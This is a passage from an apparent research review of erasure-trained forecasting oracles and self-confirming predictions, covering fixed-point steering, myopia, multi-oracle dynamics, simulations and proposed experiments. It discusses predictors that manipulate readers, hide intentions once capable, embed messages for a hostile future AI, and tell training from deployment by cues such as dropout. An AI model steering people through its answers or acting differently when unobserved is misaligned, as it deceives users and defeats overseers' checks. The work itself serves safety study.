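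Langosco makes the opposite case in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, where a consequentialist is a system that pursues its objective by any route that works, including manipulating its readers. Langosco assumes that training uses fixed data and that nobody acts on the outputs until training is over, but argues that a sufficiently general predictor will still know that people will read its answers later and can work out how to influence them on its first attempt. Langosco accepts that nothing logically forces the predictor to use this knowledge.

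Langosco expects the predictor to choose among fixed points to steer events, because training made it general only because generality improved its predictions. Even an ordinary predictor constantly makes small choices, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop thinking, and training has shaped all of them to serve accuracy. If a new way of improving accuracy becomes available, the predictor would naturally use that too. Langosco offers this as a default assumption, not a confident forecast.

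A commenter on the post objects that gradient descent would remove such a system before it became competent. Early versions would sometimes mistake a training episode for a real one and give up some accuracy to influence people who weren't there, and training would correct them. Langosco replies that a weak system wouldn't yet know how to influence anyone, so it would behave like a harmless predictor. By the time it was capable, it would also know when to hide its intentions. The commenter answers that the same argument would apply to a model that predicts well in training and shows a picture of a paperclip everywhere else. That model would also have a perfect training record, but nobody expects to get one.

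The paperclip example shows that a tie in training is no evidence for steering, so anyone who expects steering needs a positive reason for it. Langosco has one in the link between generality and pursuing an objective, which doesn't apply to paperclip pictures. But this is an argument about what is natural for a learned system, and so is the simplicity argument, which counts against steering.

The commenter's correction mechanism is easier to assess for erased episodes. Suppose the founder's oracle is a Brier maximizer that mistakes one erased episode in a hundred for a read one and announces 1 instead of 0.4. Each mistake adds 0.36 to its penalty, so its average penalty rises by 0.0036, a small but steady pressure against steering. If it makes only one mistake in 10,000, the average rises by 0.000036, which could easily be lost in the noise of training. The pressure is therefore weakest on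 models that are good at recognizing their situation, which are also the models best able to steer. Hiding the erasures well helps even if it doesn't work perfectly, because training can correct the model whenever it mistakes an erased episode for a read one.

Choosing among finished models by their accuracy in use can undo the effect of a stop-gradient, and it would favour a maximizer here too. On the founder's question, the maximizer's expected Brier penalty is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for a truthful reporter at either stable fixed point and 0.22 for an erased-world reporter. Picking the best of ten candidates is a cruder filter than millions of training steps, but it can separate models that those steps leave tied. Small experiments by David Krueger and colleagues have shown that an outer selection process of this kind can bring out an incentive that the inner training left hidden.

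### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues argue more formally that training without feedback from consequences is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They consider harms that no single mistake would cause, such as an AI escaping human oversight or gathering resources over a long period. Their predictor works behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. To cause such a harm, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly and in a coordinated way. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the probability of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering.

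They sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then at every point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R by definition, and averaging over the bands can't raise it above that. For example, using invented values, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous before training and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

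The answer depends on whether C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users before serious harm followed. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10 to the power −20,000. For C, they argue that training does not use the consequences of deployed answers, so it has no signal favouring the dangerous predictors and could concentrate on them only by accident.

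The example with 10,000 errors is the weakest part, though Bengio and colleagues present it as an illustration, not as an assumption of the theorem. Errors in a neural network are rarely independent. A single rule inside the model, such as "underestimate the risk whenever this plan is involved", would produce all 10,000 at once, so the relevant question is how common such rules are among networks that also predict well. Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, which could prove that R is too large but not that it is small.

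Erasure training shares the feature that keeps C low, since the effects of read answers never enter the score. This makes a long, coordinated campaign less likely than training on the results of published forecasts would. The bound is less reassuring about fixed points. In this argument, a dangerous predictor has to depart from honest probabilities many times, but an oracle that picks 0.1 over 0.9 for the founder makes no error, and that one answer is enough to sink her company. Bengio and colleagues don't leave that choice to the predictor. Their predictor only estimates what would follow each possible announcement, and separate code selects an announcement by criteria that people have written down and can audit.

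### Goals that reach past one question

A myopic predictor optimizes only its score on the current question. A non-myopic predictor, such as one that gives up accuracy now to get easier questions later, has an incentive to influence much more than the event it is predicting.

Dai argued to Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, that gradient descent should remove such long-term goals. A model that gives up accuracy now for accuracy later has a higher loss on the current episode, so the gradient leads away from it. If some parameters control how far ahead the model optimizes, training will keep shortening that horizon until it covers only the present question. Hubinger replied that models with long-term goals might be simpler or easier for training to find, even if nothing rewards those goals. His main example was reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to value later steps within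 an episode and might naturally go on valuing what comes after the episode ends.

Dai's argument is the more convincing one for an oracle that gives a single number per episode, because the episode has no later steps for the oracle to learn to value. But the argument depends on the training method. A participant in the same discussion described a procedure that scrambles the whole network whenever it fails an episode and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. Each decision to scramble depends only on the current episode, but a network that goes unscrambled for long will tend to be one that also makes its future episodes easy. The participant thought evolutionary methods might have this property, though ordinary gradient descent does not.

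Dai's argument also requires the model to lose accuracy in an episode that counts, which a model that recognizes read episodes can avoid. Some long-term goals can be pursued without losing any accuracy. Suppose an oracle is myopic except that it breaks ties between equally good answers by choosing the one that will make later questions easier. In an erased episode exactly one answer gets the best expected score, so the tie-break is never used and training can't correct it. On the founder's curve, 0.1 and 0.9 are both true and have the same expected penalty under both the Brier and the log score. An oracle that wanted to maximize correct answers might announce 0.9, because a founder who is still in business will come back with more questions. One that wanted to minimize errors might announce 0.1, so that she stops asking. Even if the operators also scored the read episodes, the scores couldn't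 distinguish these two oracles from each other or from a truthful reporter. The swap test could, because changing which outcome brings more questions would change the answers of both steering oracles.

Rubi and Johannes call this possibility certainly dangerous, but they can't see how training would produce a model that uses future effects to break ties but is otherwise myopic. They think a myopic oracle would be much more likely to announce the first fixed point it found or, if it knew of several, the one with the highest expected accuracy. Their doubt is reasonable, because erased episodes would neither create nor remove such a tie-break. The preference would have to come from somewhere else, such as earlier training on tasks where the future mattered. Exact ties like the founder's are also rare, and if a model usually broke them by expected accuracy, a long-term preference would seldom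 affect the choice.

Rubi and Johannes also distinguish between the goal of making a forecast that is accurate at the time and the goal of having it turn out accurate in hindsight. These goals lead to different behavior only if the oracle gets a later chance to affect the event. Suppose it has told the founder 0.9, and a month later she asks which of two suppliers is more likely to deliver on time. An oracle with the hindsight goal has an incentive to bias its answer towards whatever helps her company succeed. If it had told her 0.1, it would have an incentive to recommend the worse supplier. An erased forecast creates the same incentive, since the oracle could use its answer about the supplier, which she does read, to make its hidden forecast about her company come true before anyone scores it.

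## Can self-confirming answers enter through the erased episodes?

People can still read other forecasts when one answer is hidden. If the founder hears no forecast at all in an erased episode, the independence condition holds for her and training rewards 0.4. If she hears another forecast that is linked to the hidden one, the outcome used for scoring includes her reaction to that other forecast. Training can then pull the oracle towards a self-confirming answer, even if the oracle has no information about its readers.

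### Two oracles

Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each own an erasure-trained oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer, but it accounts for people seeing the other's.

Suppose many founders in the same position consult two oracles, A and B, whose operators erase answers rarely and independently. Each oracle was first trained alone, so both start by announcing 0.40. When A's operators erase its answer, the founder still reads 0.40 from B, and her chance of success is f(0.40), or 0.31. A therefore learns to announce 0.31. In B's erased episodes, founders now read 0.31 from A, so B learns to announce 0.23. If the two keep retraining in turn, both their answers approach 0.10.

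A truthful reporter that starts from 0.40 goes through the same sequence. Here, though, neither oracle needs to estimate f, because A's erased episodes show how founders react to B. Any two forecasting systems that learn from outcomes could do this, even simple ones. Capable models could do it faster by predicting each other's answers and going through the whole sequence within one question.

The pair stops changing only when each oracle announces the probability that the other's answer produces, so that p_A = f(p_B) and p_B = f(p_A). If f never falls as the announcement rises, the two answers must be equal. If p_A were lower than p_B, then f(p_A) would be at most f(p_B), so p_B would be at most p_A, a contradiction. On the founder's curve, the pair can therefore settle only at 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9.

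For some reaction functions, an equilibrium need not be a fixed point, although Rubi and Johannes say that only fixed points are equilibria. On the bridge where drivers avoid a forecast traffic jam, A could always announce 0.9 and B could always announce 0.1. When A's answer is hidden, drivers read 0.1, take the bridge, and cause a jam with probability 0.9. When B's is hidden, they read 0.9 and stay away, so the probability of a jam is 0.1. Both oracles have perfectly calibrated training records, yet drivers read contradictory forecasts on an ordinary day, when neither answer is hidden.

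These resting pairs are Nash equilibria, which researchers often use to define stability among several predictors, according to the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026). The oracles may also never settle. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that several predictors of the same outcome can converge under suitable conditions, but that their forecasts can become unstable and even chaotic if their updates are too large.

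The damage depends on how much attention the other oracle gets. Suppose people who hear only B give it a weight of 0.1, people who hear only A give it a weight of 0.9, and they otherwise act as they would without a forecast. A then settles at about 0.38, close to the erased-world answer. B settles at about 0.30 because it mostly learns how people react to A.

In practice, the rival may be almost a copy of the oracle. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that 1,000 trading agents built on the same language model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, although mixing different models reduces the correlation substantially. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI forecasting as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. If thousands of users get nearly the same forecast, hiding it from one of them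 hardly changes what the public has heard.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests fixing this by having the oracles share their random numbers. A's and B's answers are then erased together, founders hear nothing, and 0.4 is again the best answer for both. Independent erasures would coincide too rarely to wait for. If each operator erases one answer in a hundred, two oracles' answers are erased together once in 10,000 questions, and five oracles' answers once in ten billion.

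Sharing a coin requires rival companies to recognize the same question in different words and to withhold their answers from the same customer at the same time. Each has a commercial reason to answer anyway, since an answer is worth most when no one else will give one. A popular forecaster outside the agreement can also undo much of the benefit.

### Asking again

A single oracle can cause the problem if people repeat their questions. The founder gets no reply on Monday, so she rewords her question on Tuesday, reads 0.40, and succeeds with probability 0.31. The operators then score Monday's hidden answer against that outcome. Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen because operators want answers to all their questions.

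Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against putting an erased question to a second oracle. If E₁ and E₂ are the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased, the operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers stay hidden. But the first oracle is rewarded for estimating E(F | E₁), which may include the effect of people reading the second answer.

Now let a share r of the founders who get no reply ask again, and ignore the rare cases where the second reply disappears too. If the oracle announces p, success in its erased episodes has probability

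r · f(p) + (1 − r) · 0.4.

The table shows where an oracle that starts at 0.40 ends up if it keeps training on these episodes.

| Share who ask again | Answer the oracle settles on | Chance of success once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An occasional repeat does little harm. The answer gets close to a fixed point only when most of the erased questions come back.

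Monday's hidden number still influences nobody, but the link exists because the same model, with the same weights, produces Tuesday's number. Ordinary gradient descent treats the recorded outcome as given, so it doesn't compare the scores of different fixed points. Selection among finished models does compare them. If every founder asks again, a model that always announces 1 gets a better Brier score in its erased episodes than a model that announces 0.1. Comparing candidates only on their erased episodes was supposed to keep selection from favouring score maximizers, but it favours them when enough questions are repeated.

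Regularly updated forecasts have the same weakness. Suppose an oracle publishes a new forecast of a company's annual result every morning. If the operators hide Wednesday's forecast, investors still remember Tuesday's, so the oracle learns to predict their reaction to Tuesday's. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a post by Maxwell, describes operators who keep asking the same question and getting different answers until the predictor happens to give one that no longer changes. The predictor only has to receive news about its last forecast and doesn't need self-awareness. Maxwell adds that a more capable predictor might foresee the whole process and give the final answer immediately.

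The fix is to erase related questions together. If the operators hide one answer, they must also hide the answers to every rewording, follow-up and later update until the outcome is known. *Contest*, a 2019 competition that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, has similarly strict rules. The oracle runs once per episode, and entrants must justify using other oracles on the same problem.

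A founder who asks about next year could therefore lose all her forecasts for a year. Somebody also has to decide which questions belong to the group. "Will my largest investor put in more money?" is a different question, but its answer reveals a lot about her prospects. Rubi and Johannes see repetition as a special case of this wider problem, because answers logically connected to a hidden answer can reveal information about it.

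Strict grouping also rules out some ambitious uses. In Evan Hubinger's competition entry, after an erasure, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on subquestions, and an automatic system scores the hidden answer by how closely it matches the person's. Another participant worried that the oracle might slant its help to make the answer to the main question easier to predict. A reply said this shouldn't happen if the oracle cares only about its score on the current question. That is reasonable, but it relies on myopia, which erasure was supposed to make less important. Erasing the answers to the subquestions as well would leave the person without help, and a hard question may be far too much work to answer alone.

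### When people look for a substitute

People who get no answer from the oracle may hire a consultant, check a prediction market or ask a chatbot instead. The operators score the oracle against what happens, so the substitute's influence affects the score. If every founder without an answer went to a consultant who always said 0.6, the oracle would learn to announce f(0.6), about 0.54. That number is neither self-confirming nor the founder's chance in a world without forecasts. If the consultant instead quoted whatever the oracle usually tells similar companies, the effect would be the same as asking the oracle again. Both cases could arise with ordinary forecasting systems.

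A capable model could reach a fixed point if its designers told it to imagine that it didn't exist. Rubi and Johannes suggest that it would take an important question as evidence that people want to ask an oracle that question, and would predict that they build a replacement. The replacement has the same design, so it also imagines that it doesn't exist and predicts another replacement. Answers then pass back up the chain, with each layer adding one more reaction, until they stop changing.

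The answer also depends on how many oracles exist. If there is only one and nobody builds a replacement, it announces 0.40. If there are two, each answers for a hypothetical world where only the other exists and announces 0.40, so each announces 0.31. With three, each would announce 0.23, and with six, 0.12. Each answer correctly describes its hypothetical world, but the founder's forecast gets worse as more companies enter the market.

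Designers could stop the recursion by having the oracle imagine a world where nobody can build one. Rubi and Johannes think this is necessary to avoid fixed points from interacting oracles, but nobody knows how to train for it, because no coin flip can put an episode in such a world. The answers may also be of limited use. In their example, people in a world without AI might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but they wouldn't produce good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also hard to say what counts as an oracle, since trading algorithms helped cause flash crashes and people can create asset bubbles without any machines.

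A more practical suggestion is to replace the oracle in the imagined world with a simple one that gives fixed probabilities. If the replacement always gives 0.5, the real oracle gives f(0.5), about 0.42. Operators could collect training data by actually publishing 0.5 whenever they hide the real answer. But founders would ignore the number if they knew it was a dummy, and otherwise they would be acting on a forecast that nobody believed. Whoever picks the dummy also has some of the power that the design was meant to remove, because with 0.9 instead of 0.5, the real oracle would give 0.9 and the founder would probably succeed.

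### Trusting another predictor

Maxwell's main concern is a predictor that treats some other predictor as accurate. Suppose it forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising the implausible parts. In the story, an important person consults a famous forecasting machine, which the predictor rates as nearly always right. A false forecast from the machine would be implausible, so the predictor changes the forecast to match the events. But the person would act differently after hearing the new forecast, so the events have to change too. The revisions stop at a fixed point, where the forecast and the events agree.

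When a reader asked for the argument in more detail, Maxwell conceded that it might not work, because each revision repairs one mismatch by creating another, and the story may not become more plausible. He still thought that a good search method would tend to find a fixed point, since stories with a correct forecast are among the most plausible. His other example is beam search, which develops many candidate texts side by side and drops the least likely. If each candidate contains a different forecast by the machine, the search drops those where the forecast fails and keeps only the self-fulfilling ones.

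Trust in the machine can favour some forecasts over others, because its reputation for being right is evidence about what it will say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is equally likely to announce success or failure. A company that hears "failure" fails nine times in ten, and one that hears "success" succeeds three times in ten. A predictor that is certain the machine will be right must think it three times as likely to announce failure as success, because an announcement of failure is three times as likely to come true.

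Bengio and colleagues avoid this inference for their own system's published predictions by treating them as interventions, as if somebody had set the number by hand. The number can then affect the world but is not evidence about it, so the two announcements are equally likely again. Heitzig notes that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its report. This fix is harder to extend to other people's forecasts. A market price often contains information that the oracle lacks, and treating the price as an arbitrary number would discard that information.

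Training on erased episodes also corrects an oracle that announces 0.1 because it trusts an imaginary forecaster, when the founder has no other forecaster to consult. But if she really does consult a forecaster who says 0.1, her chance is 0.1 even when the oracle's answer is hidden. Repeating the forecaster's answer is then the best the oracle can do, and training teaches it to do so.

An oracle needs little intelligence to copy a real authority. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a language model can match a crowd of human forecasters by looking up the crowd's probability on a prediction market. Prediction market prices also influence events. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), trading agents and portfolio systems built on language models already use them as inputs, and many may react to the same price at nearly the same time. This shortens the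 loop from price to behaviour and back, leaving less time for new information to correct a mistake. An oracle that copies the price in its erased episodes inherits any self-confirming answer the market has reached.

Maxwell proposes asking for a prediction on the assumption that people ignore the oracle and every other superhuman predictor, now and in the future. The operators could then ask separately what would happen if they took a particular action. They can't create the assumed situation to score the answers, just as they can't create a world without oracles. Even if they hide their own forecast, investors will still know market prices.

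### A hostile agent in the erased world

Dai's list of problems that erasure doesn't solve includes an oracle that expects a hostile agent, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government, to gain control of its training signal. The oracle might then give answers that serve that agent. Commenters on *Contest* worked out how this could happen with a future AI.

Suppose the operators hide an answer about an event ten years away, and a hostile AI takes over the world before then. It finds the stored answer and can make the event match it, or simply give the oracle the maximum score. It does so only if the answer contains a message that would have persuaded readers to build the hostile AI sooner. An oracle that foresees this has a reason to include the message in all its answers, since it can't tell which ones people will read. The outcome in the erased world then depends on what the oracle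 wrote, which breaks the independence condition.

The hostile AI gains nothing from the message in its own world, where nobody read it, so it has to be willing to give something up there for the sake of a world in which the coin landed the other way. The oracle has to want a high score, predict the offer in detail and write something persuasive enough to work, none of which an ordinary forecasting system would do. The takeover also has to be likely to happen before the answer is due. Until a takeover happens, no training episode can reward an oracle for taking the offer, so the outcome depends on how a very capable, reward-seeking model behaves in a situation it has never encountered.

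If it did work, the message could travel a long way back. An oracle that predicts ten years ahead could pass it to one running a few years earlier, and so on, as long as their prediction periods overlapped. One commenter concluded that oracles with long answers shouldn't be used at all, but another thought they might still be the best option in some circumstances.

Short answers help because a probability rounded to two decimal places has only 101 possible values, which leaves little room for a message. Short prediction periods also help, since the hostile AI would have to appear and take control within days or minutes, but people then lose the long-range forecasts they may want most. To break the chain between oracles, the commenters suggested that operators stop using oracles for N days whenever they erase an answer about the next N days, and pay their customers from a kind of erasure insurance.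 That doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises without any oracle's help before the hidden answer is scored.

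## What have simulations and experiments shown?

The most direct experiment would be to train a model only on answers that nobody reads, let it recognize when people will read its answer, and see which self-confirming answer it gives. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but researchers have tested several parts of the question separately.

### Armstrong's four oracles

In 2019 Armstrong simulated four simple oracles facing the same readers. Each turn, an oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and its loss is the squared difference between x and the outcome. The outcome is random, but its average depends on the announcement:

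- f(x) = 2x + 2 if x is at most −1
- f(x) = x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is at least 1.

The curve meets the diagonal at −2, an unstable fixed point where the slope is 2, and at 4, a stable one where the slope is about −0.83. There is no noise for announcements below −2.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for announcements between −2.5 and 1, and a standard deviation equal to the announcement above that. An oracle that announces 4 is therefore right on average but has an average loss of 16.

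Armstrong added one exception, a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss drops to zero. This region represents an answer that cheats by hacking the set-up or tricking people.

| Oracle | What it announced in the end | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Picks the best of 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| Picks the best of 101 values | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
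| Learns only from erased turns | 1 | 0 in erased turns, leaving out the noise |

The first oracle starts from a random number and then always announces the average of the outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. The share of runs that got stuck at −5 was close to 30%, which is the share of starting values below −2, the border between the basins. The oracle's loss was lower in the early turns than after it had settled, so learning made its forecasts worse. It did not select answers for low loss, and it usually reached the fixed point with the most noise.

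The second and third oracles are score maximizers. They try every permitted answer during the first 1,000 turns, then keep the one with the lowest average loss. The second could choose only whole numbers, and half the time it chose −3. That answer is false, because announcing it produces an outcome of −4, but the squared error of 1 is no worse than the error from noise at the true answer, −2. The third could choose any multiple of 0.1 and found the cheating answer, 2.5. The second avoided cheating only because 2.5 isn't a whole number, so its shorter list of answers would not have protected it if Armstrong had put the flaw at 2.

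The fourth oracle has a one-in-ten chance of erasure each turn. In an erased turn, the system publishes 0 in place of the oracle's number, and the average outcome is f(0) = 1. The oracle averages only these outcomes and soon settles at 1. Cheating by announcing 2.5 would gain it nothing, because nobody reads its number in an erased turn. But 1 isn't a fixed point, because the average outcome is 2 when people read a forecast of 1. It also isn't quite the average outcome if people read no forecast, because in erased turns they read 0. If the system had published −1 instead, the oracle would have learned to announce 0.

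The simulation confirms what the scoring rewards, but it can't show how a model would generalize. The fourth oracle is a running average that stores one number and receives no input, so it has to give readers the same answer it gives in erased turns, which is 1. A more flexible model with the same training record could announce 1 in erased turns and something else to readers. For example, a truthful reporter that started from 1 and repeatedly corrected itself would go to 2, 3.67 and 4.22, and end at 4, while a score maximizer would announce 2.5.

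The neural network that Armstrong and O'Rourke trained on their toy market has the same limitation, because nothing in its input marked the episodes in which its answers were read, and each company had only one self-confirming answer. In their simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues calculated what an ideal maximizer would announce and did not train a model.

### When selection rewards influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training teaches a system to exploit its own influence. They built two small environments in which a learner can improve its later scores by changing what it will face next. They then examined which training methods would teach it to do so when the designers intended it to pursue only its immediate score.

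In the first environment, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This adds about 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error now and removes the first number's whole variance from its error in the next round.

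The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

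Plain gradient training almost always behaved as intended in both environments. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners in large populations often sacrificed present performance for later gains, although the loss and reward formulas hadn't changed. These failures were more common when replacements were more frequent. They also occurred with a different outer training loop, which rewarded total performance over several steps.

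Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, failed even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. Because it usually repeats its last move, it mostly recorded the rewards of cooperating in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. It therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. Krueger and colleagues got this result only when they started the agent with an artificial record of a poor reward for defecting and a favourable first round. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

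They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. The extra influence appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

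Their remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next to arrive. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in the two small environments, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and a replacement at every step. Rotation didn't help with the recommender.

Unlike an erasure-trained oracle, these learners trained on the results of their own influence. But hiding some answers wouldn't by itself fix the first environment, because erasure only stops an answer from affecting its own score, and answers that are read can still affect later questions. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1 and the operators erase one round in a hundred. A predictor that always announces 0 and 0 has a total squared error of 2 in erased rounds. One that always announces 0 and 0.51 has an error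 of about 1.27, because people almost always read its previous answer, which made the current round easier. If operators kept the models with the best erased-round scores, they would select the one that exploits its influence, even though no model could tell which rounds were erased.

### What followed

Bengio and colleagues have since made avoiding this kind of selection a design requirement. They exclude deployment results from both the training updates and the choice of future predictors, so developers couldn't keep whichever version was most accurate in use. Heitzig cites the 2020 experiments to support the suggestion that a hidden preference for predictable worlds could arise through the choice among self-confirming answers. Neither paper includes a training experiment that tests whether this happens after erasure.

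Most research on performative prediction aims to adapt models to their own influence on the data, whereas erasure keeps that influence out of training. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers another remedy, competition between predictors.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the gap between training and use. Its authors prove limits on how badly a model can generalize when its predictions influence the training sample, the wider population or both. In their worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true and the wider population makes them false, so the model looks good in training and fails in use. In erased episodes, nobody reacts to the hidden answer,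 so reactions can't make the model look good in training. But these episodes also provide no evidence of how readers will react.

### Forecasts and language models

In 2023, *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposed an experiment with a language model. The experimenters tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then repeat the question but say they will ignore the answer. If the model names simpler experiments in the first case, it may be choosing a future that is easy to predict.

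Nobody seems to have published results from this test. It would cost little to run, and its two conditions resemble read and erased episodes. But a commercial chatbot has also learned to please its users, and it might suggest a simple experiment because that is good advice. The result would show how that chatbot behaves, but it would be weak evidence about a model trained only on unread answers.

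Language models can also simulate the readers. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes groups of language models that influence one another's opinion of a claim. For the small model Qwen3 8B, the researchers used 336 separate queries per claim to estimate how one agent responds to the others. They used this estimate to calculate the fixed points for a whole group, then ran groups of 32 agents to check the calculation.

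For one claim, the calculation gave stable points near 0 and at 1, and an unstable point at 0.21. Groups that began with 4 of the 32 agents on one side, a share of 0.125, finished with an average share of 0.20. Groups that began with 12, 20 or 28 all finished unanimous. The observed tipping point was 0.19, close to the predicted 0.21. For another claim, the calculation gave only one fixed point, at 1, and every group reached it.

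These groups show that a crowd of language models can have several self-confirming states, and that experimenters can estimate the border between those states from individual reactions. They don't show how a forecaster would choose, because no oracle makes an announcement in them. A similar crowd could serve as the audience in a test of an oracle.

If the readers are language models or people, the experimenters first have to check that forecasts change what they do. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the event happens with probability α₀ after one announcement and α₁ after another, and s is the sum of the two, they estimate the minimum number of trials per announcement as

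N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

for a test at the usual 5% level. Suppose a founder's chance of success is 0.40 if she hears nothing and 0.31 if she reads a forecast of 0.40. The formula gives about 217 founders in each group. Even then the test would miss the effect about half the time, because the expected difference only just reaches the threshold. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly twice as many.

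### Can a model tell training from use?

Random erasure gives a guarantee only if the model can't recognize the read episodes. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible cue unrelated to the question's wording. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and is normally disabled in use, so a model that detects it has evidence that it is being trained.

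Researchers showed eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, two sentences at a time and disturbed the models' internal processing of one of them. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model identified the affected sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. In a second test, the models saw one sentence and had to say whether their processing of it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, none answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest dropout levels tested, most answered yes at least 66% of the time.

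Telling dropout from ordinary random noise was harder. Without examples, two Qwen models got better at it as the disturbance grew stronger, and most of the others improved after seeing a few labelled examples. According to their technical manuals, none of the eight models had trained with either disturbance.

Suppose engineers building an erasure-trained oracle flip the coin after it answers, as they should, but then run the question through the network again with dropout on to calculate the training update. The oracle could learn to give the erased-world answer when it detects dropout, and the guarantee wouldn't cover its live answers, which it gives without dropout. Using the same dropout setting in both cases would fix this. Many recent language models don't use dropout, and the experiments show only that models can report it when asked, not that any model uses it to change its forecasts.

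Large commercial models seem to have other cues. Fornasiere and colleagues cite a June 2026 system card in which Anthropic reports that its recent models can distinguish training data from deployment data. According to a September card, the model showed awareness of a grader in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. Dates can also be a cue. Price, Panickssery and colleagues could tell from models' internal activity, with 90% accuracy, whether an event was in the past or the future. They also trained models to switch behaviour on seeing headlines from after the models' training data ended. An oracle frozen after a year of erasures and then sold would see such headlines every day.

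### A direct test

An experiment on the central question needs readers whose reaction function is known and a model that can understand that it has readers. An ordinary small network with an extra "read" input isn't enough. If that input is zero in every erased episode, gradient training never changes the weights attached to it, so switching it on would shift the answer by an amount that depends on the random starting weights.

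A small language model could first learn what being read means from other forecasters' records. The experiment would have three stages:

1. The model studies past cases in which other forecasters announced random numbers about bank runs. Each record states whether depositors read the number and whether a run followed.
2. The model makes its own forecasts. All its training in this stage comes from erased episodes, and none of them contains the line "depositors will read this answer".
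3. The experimenters stop training, add that line to new questions, and record the answers.

The random announcements in the first stage let the model learn the reaction function without copying forecasters who already look for self-confirming answers.

The founder's curve is a poor choice for the readers, because a small error in what the model learned would remove the two upper fixed points. The bank-run curve from Oesterheld and colleagues, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, can tolerate a larger error. The experimenters should ask about banks with different erased-world answers, since a single erased-world answer can't distinguish all the rules.

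| Rule the model has learned | Answer if a = 0.4 | Answer if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Erased-world reporter | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Reports the reaction to the erased-world answer | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Truthful reporter, searches from a | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Truthful reporter, searches from 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Truthful reporter, scans down from 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score maximizer, log score | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Score maximizer, Brier score | 1 | 1 |

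Intermediate answers would also be informative, because a truthful reporter that starts from 0.4 and stops early would answer 0.36 after one correction, 0.30 after two or 0.25 after three.

Before interpreting an answer of 0.40, the experimenters would have to ask the same model what happens when another forecaster announces 0.40 and depositors read it. If its answer isn't close to 0.36, the model may be announcing the erased-world answer only because it can't predict how depositors react. For a control group of models, the experimenters could include the line about depositors in half the erased episodes. These models should announce 0.40 and 0.70 with or without the line, and any other result would suggest a mistake in the set-up.

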